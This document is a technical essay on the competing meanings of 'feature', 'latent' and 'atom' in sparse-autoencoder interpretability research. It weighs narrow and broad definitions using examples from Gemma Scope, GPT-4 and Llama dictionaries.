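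Removing any one of the six neurons did almost nothing, because they are redundant. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Groups like this also fall far short of explaining the whole model. With at most 128 neurons per group, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3 per cent. The unexplained contributions may involve computations spread over many neurons, or groups that the method failed to find.

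### "One meaning" by input and by effect

The word "feature" had come to imply both having one meaning and coming from a sparse autoencoder, and the 2026 studies separate the two. A neuron that responds to one concept is monosemantic, so it is a feature if the word means a monosemantic unit, but not if it means a column of an autoencoder's decoder, as Deng and colleagues define it. "Zoom In" had already used the word for single neurons in 2020, so the return to neurons also revives an older usage.

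Neurons have an advantage as units because the architecture fixes their number, so nobody has to choose a dictionary size, and retraining an autoencoder can't change the list. But neurons can also split. In Cammarata's larger image networks, neurons for particular kinds of car replaced the general car neuron. If no general car neuron remains in the largest networks, then "car" is not a feature under the large-network definition of Elhage and colleagues, even though small networks have a neuron for it.

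Superposition would remain even if each neuron had exactly one meaning. Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 460,000 neurons, all of which write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Their output vectors could not all be at right angles to one another, and the stream would have to carry many more properties than it has dimensions. Cammarata disputes only that this overlap makes the neurons themselves arbitrary mixtures.

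How many meanings a unit has also depends on whether we examine its inputs or its effects. Neuron 2760 has at least two meanings by input, a password cracker and a Gospel, but one by effect, the word "John". If the imagined neuron for Michael Jordan added a mixture of "basketball" and "Chicago", it would have one meaning by input and two by effect. Dretske's and Millikan's accounts of representation disagree about such cases because Dretske's starts from what a state indicates and Millikan's from how the rest of the system uses it.

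Whether to judge a neuron by its inputs or its effect depends on the task. Someone who wants to detect conversations about password cracking should judge neuron 2760 by its inputs, and it also fires on the New Testament. To explain why the model wrote "John", it makes more sense to judge the neuron by its effect, which is easy to understand.

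## The proposal to say "latent", and the case for each definition

In August 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to stop using "feature" for the directions a dictionary learns. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the team's report on the autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues used to study absorption, calls these directions *latents* to distinguish them from the "conceptual features" that, by hypothesis, make up a language model's activation vectors. The team acknowledges in a footnote that earlier papers, including some of its own, had used "feature" for both. The report's introduction still describes the collection as having more than 30 million "learned features".

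### Smith's argument

The Gemma Scope report gave little justification for the change, so Lewis Smith, one of its authors, argued for it separately in *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*. Smith makes up a sentence in which a network represents features of the input with linear features, which feature 3242 of an autoencoder recovers well. "Feature" means something different each time. Smith calls this sloppy at best, and at worst a way of assuming that an autoencoder's units are interpretable or useful, which researchers should test instead.

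Written out in full, the assumption would look like this:

1. An autoencoder trained on a model's activity outputs features.
2. Features are the properties that the model represents.
3. So the autoencoder outputs the properties that the model represents.

Step 1 is true if a feature is a unit of the dictionary, and step 2 is true if a feature is something the model represents. The conclusion follows only if "feature" means the same thing in both steps. Nobody argues this way explicitly, and replacing "feature" with "latent" in step 1 would make the change in meaning obvious.

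The title of Sun and colleagues' paper, "Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs", depends on the distinction between latents and features. It reports a finding if a feature is something in the model, and their retraining test is evidence for that finding. If every unit of an autoencoder were a feature, the title would be true by definition. Their abstract still calls latents features when it mentions "dense features in retrained SAEs".

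Smith uses the example of numbers to distinguish three questions: whether a network has any localised representation of numbers, how many dimensions that representation uses and where in the model it is, and whether some latent in a particular dictionary describes it well. Claude 3.5 Haiku did have a localised representation of the character count, a curve lying mostly in six dimensions. No single latent described it well, because it took ten to cover the curve.

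The proposal removes only one of the three meanings of "feature". Smith would keep the word for both the property of the text and the model's representation of that property, so the complaint by Williams and colleagues that the word covers both content and vehicle still applies.

### "Atom", and the trouble with "latent"

One reader who replied to Smith said the term "SAE feature" made it harder to think clearly, and hoped the rest of the field would drop it. Another preferred "atom", which Smith had used for a linear direction in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith thought "atom" would have worked just as well, and had chosen "latent" only because the Gemma Scope report used it. Someone also objected in a reply that the units aren't atomic, because they split in larger dictionaries and because UMAP, a mapping method, finds structure among units with similar meanings. The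 critic admitted that physical atoms aren't indivisible either, but the objection persuaded at least one supporter of "atom" to give it up.

The word "atom" has since acquired a stricter meaning. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a formal theory of basic units because neurons have too many meanings, while autoencoder features reconstruct activity imperfectly and split or merge when the settings change. Its definition requires an atom to explain the model's activity accurately and to stay clear when the model sees different text. Calling each autoencoder unit an atom would now be a stronger claim than calling it a feature.

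"Latent" is also ambiguous. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) uses it for the autoencoder's units, but also calls the model's own activation vector "the residual stream latent". In causal representation learning, which tries to recover the hidden causes behind data, the latents are those causes. Joshi and colleagues use the word this way when they report that latents cannot be recovered without supervision unless one assumes additional structure. This meaning is close to what Smith calls a feature.

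### Who changed and who didn't

Gao and colleagues wrote of "dead latents" and a "16 million latent autoencoder" two months before DeepMind's Gemma Scope. DeepMind added the distinction between "feature" and "latent". Chanin and colleagues explicitly followed it in 2024, though in places they still call their latent for "short" "feature 1085". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives one of the clearest statements of the convention, defining a feature as a ground-truth concept that the model operates on and a latent as a learned direction that *may* encode one.

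*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) partly follows the proposal. It traces circuits through 425,984 latents, 16,384 for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, but calls the results "feature circuits" because researchers commonly interpret latents as features the model uses, which is the assumption Smith wanted tested.

Other writers keep "feature" for the unit and use "concept" for what it might stand for. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) treats a one-to-one match between features and concepts as the ideal, and says that a dictionary that is too large contains "dead features". *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) calls any single dimension of a layer's output a feature, and uses the word interchangeably with "neuron" and "activation". It calls a feature *interpretable* if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. These papers make much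 the same distinction as Smith, but with a different pair of words. Either vocabulary works for a careful writer, but a reader who opens a paper in the middle can't tell which one it follows.

DeepMind's later wording is hard to classify for this reason. In the demonstration for *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind promises to examine "Safety-Relevant Features and Circuits in Gemma 3". Under Smith's convention, "features" is correct if it refers to what Gemma represents, but incorrect if it refers to the units on display.

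### Definitions in current use

In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues list four things that interpretability researchers call a feature: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of an autoencoder's dictionary, and a node in a circuit. They consider the dictionary element the dominant meaning. They write that all four are internal units of the model that one can intervene on. This doesn't quite fit the dictionary element, which belongs to the autoencoder. Researchers can use it to intervene on the model only by adding its contribution back into the model's activations.

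Their own definition is none of the four. If $a$ is the activation vector and $\phi$ is a map, possibly a learned one, to a space where structure may be easier to see, then

$$h = \phi(a), \qquad \text{a feature is any subspace } S \subset \mathbb{R}^{d_h},$$

where $d_h$ is the number of dimensions of $h$. Whether a feature means anything is a separate question that needs its own evidence. The subspace is in the space of $h$ and not of $a$, which is easy to miss. If $\phi$ is an autoencoder's encoder, the features are lines and planes among the latents' activations, and another dictionary supplies different ones. If $\phi$ leaves the activations alone, every line through the origin of activation space is a feature. The direction (0.6, 0.8) for Arabic counts, and so do its infinitely many neighbours. Nobody could count features under this definition, but nobody could mistake the existence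 of one for a discovery.

Barez and colleagues define a feature much more strictly, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is predictive of a concept and causally relevant to its presence or expression. "Structure" allows for curves as well as directions. They say that a concept needn't have a natural human description, but about a page later they introduce features as representations of "human-interpretable" concepts. They also have a section on "dead features" and say that many extracted features may be "non-causal or illusory". By their definition, a dead unit is not a feature, since it predicts nothing, and neither is a non-causal one. Their term "candidate feature" is better. They use it when warning that a direction for steering refusal may be only one of several structures a model uses for refusal.

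*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, falls between these, defining features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. Heap and colleagues had noted in 2025 that it was becoming common to think of features as low-dimensional subspaces instead. Three cases from earlier work show how much the definitions disagree: a latent that never fires; a latent that picks out English sentences but can be removed with almost no effect, like those Wong and colleagues found in Llama; and the plane in which Llama arranges the days of the week.

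| A feature is … | Dead latent | English latent without effect | Weekday plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| a unit of an autoencoder | yes | yes | no |
| a direction for an interpretable concept | no | yes | no |
| any subspace (Joshi and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes |
| a structure that predicts and affects a concept (Barez and colleagues) | no | no | yes |

The "no" for the English latent in the last row is provisional, because a structure can fail the causal test and still belong to a mechanism that matters. Removing one of several redundant parts may change nothing, as Shilov and colleagues found with their six neurons for "an".

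### The case for the narrow meaning

In the narrow meaning, a "feature" is a unit of a sparse autoencoder. The advantage of this definition is that it leaves no doubt about what is being discussed. Each unit has a number in a published file, and anyone with the file can list the texts on which the unit fires and hold it at a chosen value, without first agreeing on what it represents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* repeats an example from Templeton and colleagues, who held a unit for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum. Claude then advised a user to walk across a bridge to get to a grocery store down the street, instead of simply walking there. That result would stand even if the label "transit infrastructure" turned out to be wrong.

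The narrow meaning also lets researchers compare results. Gao and colleagues adopted the rule that Templeton and colleagues had used for counting dead units. About 65 per cent of units were dead in the largest dictionary for Claude, but only 7 per cent were in a 16-million-unit dictionary for GPT-4. If the definition had required each unit to mean something, the two groups would have had to agree on what counts as meaning before comparing their results.

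We can also use the narrow meaning without assuming what should be tested. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt adopt it openly in the coffee paper, then investigate how features relate to human concepts. Their working hypothesis is that a human-interpretable feature must respond reliably to a concept in the input, and that manipulating the feature must change the corresponding concept in the output. It then makes sense to ask whether a feature is interpretable. For the feature that fires on "coffin", the answer depends on whether we call it "coffee" or "coff".

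Other sciences have named things by what an instrument showed. The landing page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* compares sparse autoencoders to the microscopes biologists use to study cells. The comparison also applies to naming, because Robert Hooke coined "cell" in 1665 for compartments he saw in cork through a microscope. He was seeing only the walls of dead cells, but the name did no harm, and biologists kept it as they learned what living cells contain.

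But a second microscope shows the same cells, whereas an autoencoder trained from another seed gives a partly different list of features, and a larger one splits and merges them. *Methodological disaster zone* goes further, pointing out that even zero reconstruction error and a fixed level of sparsity don't uniquely determine the features. A name taken from the instrument is harmless when different instruments give the same results. Autoencoders often don't, so a sentence about "the model's features" in the narrow sense is partly about one autoencoder's training run.

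Defining features as whatever the dictionary contains also creates a logical problem, because the dictionary then can't have missed any. Yet when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their 16-million-unit autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The reconstruction lacked something GPT-4 uses to make predictions, but the narrow meaning rules out calling it a feature.

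### The case for the broad meaning

In the broad meaning, a feature is an input property that the model represents, in whatever form and whether or not any tool has found it. This definition lets researchers judge how well a tool finds features. Gao and colleagues put together 61 yes-or-no tasks, on properties such as sentiment and the language of a text, and checked how well the best single latent for each task predicted the answer. They describe this as testing whether the autoencoder had recovered features they expected to be there. The test makes sense only if the features are defined independently of the autoencoder.

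It also fits the way engineers talk. They called the number of holes in a handwritten digit a feature before anyone trained a network on such digits, and we can ask whether a hand-built column, a probe and a neuron all capture that feature. The fit isn't perfect, because engineers have also long called hidden activations "learned features", which favours the narrow meaning.

The stronger reason for the broad meaning is that it doesn't settle in advance what a representation looks like. A feature can be a circle of weekdays, something active on most tokens, or something people have no word for. Someone who uses the narrow meaning has to describe all of these through the latents that a sparsity penalty happens to favour. The broad meaning also doesn't depend on which dictionary is trained. Gemma could identify S as the first letter of "short" before DeepMind trained any dictionary on the model,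 and retraining every dictionary wouldn't change that ability.

The broad meaning gives no procedure for listing a model's features. When a search fails, a defender can always say that the dictionary was too small or that the searchers looked for the wrong properties. Smith remarked in the comments on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that researchers had often left the feature hypothesis vague, which makes it hard to disprove. Even the test with 61 tasks depends on someone's judgement about what to look for, and Gao and colleagues admit that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Without any restriction, the non-robust patterns of Ilyas and colleagues would also count as features wherever a classifier relies on them.

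Barez and colleagues' definition is the most serious attempt to fix this, because it requires a claimed feature to pass two tests that it could fail. The drawback is that very few of the things the literature now calls features have passed both.

### Four claims, rewritten

Much of the dispute can be seen in what happens to ordinary sentences when a writer has to pick one meaning.

| Claim | Narrow meaning | Broad meaning |
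|---|---|---|
| "The model has a deception feature" | A unit in our dictionary has the label "deception". *True once someone writes the label.* | The model represents deception, and this affects its output. *Testable.* |
| "This feature is inactive" | The unit's activation is zero here. *Testable by reading one number.* | The model is not representing the property here. *Testable, and sometimes false when the narrow claim is true.* |
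| "We found ten million features" | We trained an autoencoder with ten million units. *True by definition.* | The model represents ten million different properties, and we have identified them. *False if many units are dead or duplicates; otherwise unproven.* |
| "Features are universal across models" | Dictionaries for different models contain the same units. *Testable, and false if it means all units.* | Different models represent the same properties. *Testable, with support in some cases.* |

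Taken literally, the narrow version of the deception claim is false, because the unit belongs to the autoencoder, not the model. The broad version needs the kind of evidence an intervention gives, and even then the answer depends on which of two standards is used. Joshi and colleagues ask whether a "deception feature" is something the model genuinely represents (ontological faithfulness) or a useful fiction that helps people predict and steer it (instrumental adequacy). If pushing along a direction reliably makes a model more deceptive, the direction is adequate for steering, but it could still be a mixture of several things the model treats separately, only one of which concerns deception.

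"This feature is inactive" can mean that a latent does not activate or that the model does not represent the property. On the word "short", only the first is true, because the "starts with S" latent does not activate but Gemma still represents the initial S. If a safety monitor reported "deception feature inactive", the report would mean only that the latent was inactive, but the operator would probably take it to mean that the model was not representing deception.

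A researcher sets the count of ten million by typing a number into a configuration file. Such totals grow when a team trains several dictionaries on the same activations. For Gemma Scope, the team trained dictionaries of seven sizes on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, doubling from 16,384 units to 1,048,576. Together they hold 2,080,768 units, all describing the same activation vectors. In the same sentence as their total of 30 million features, Lieberum and colleagues say that many "likely overlap". Overlap would reduce the count only in the broad sense of "feature", since two overlapping units are still two features in the narrow sense.

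Ronge and colleagues take two forms of universality from a survey by Bereska and Gavves. The strong form says that all models converge on the same basic units of computation, and the weak form says that models converge on similar features if their task, data and architecture are similar. Ronge and colleagues had to assume the weak form because they tested claims about Claude on Llama. Under the narrow meaning of "feature", a complete match is ruled out even within a single model, because changing the seed changes the dictionary. Under the broad meaning, shared examples such as the weekday circles in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama are some evidence for the weak form, but a handful of them can't establish the strong form. If "feature" means only a property of the input, universality is true by definition, because "short" starts with S regardless of the model.
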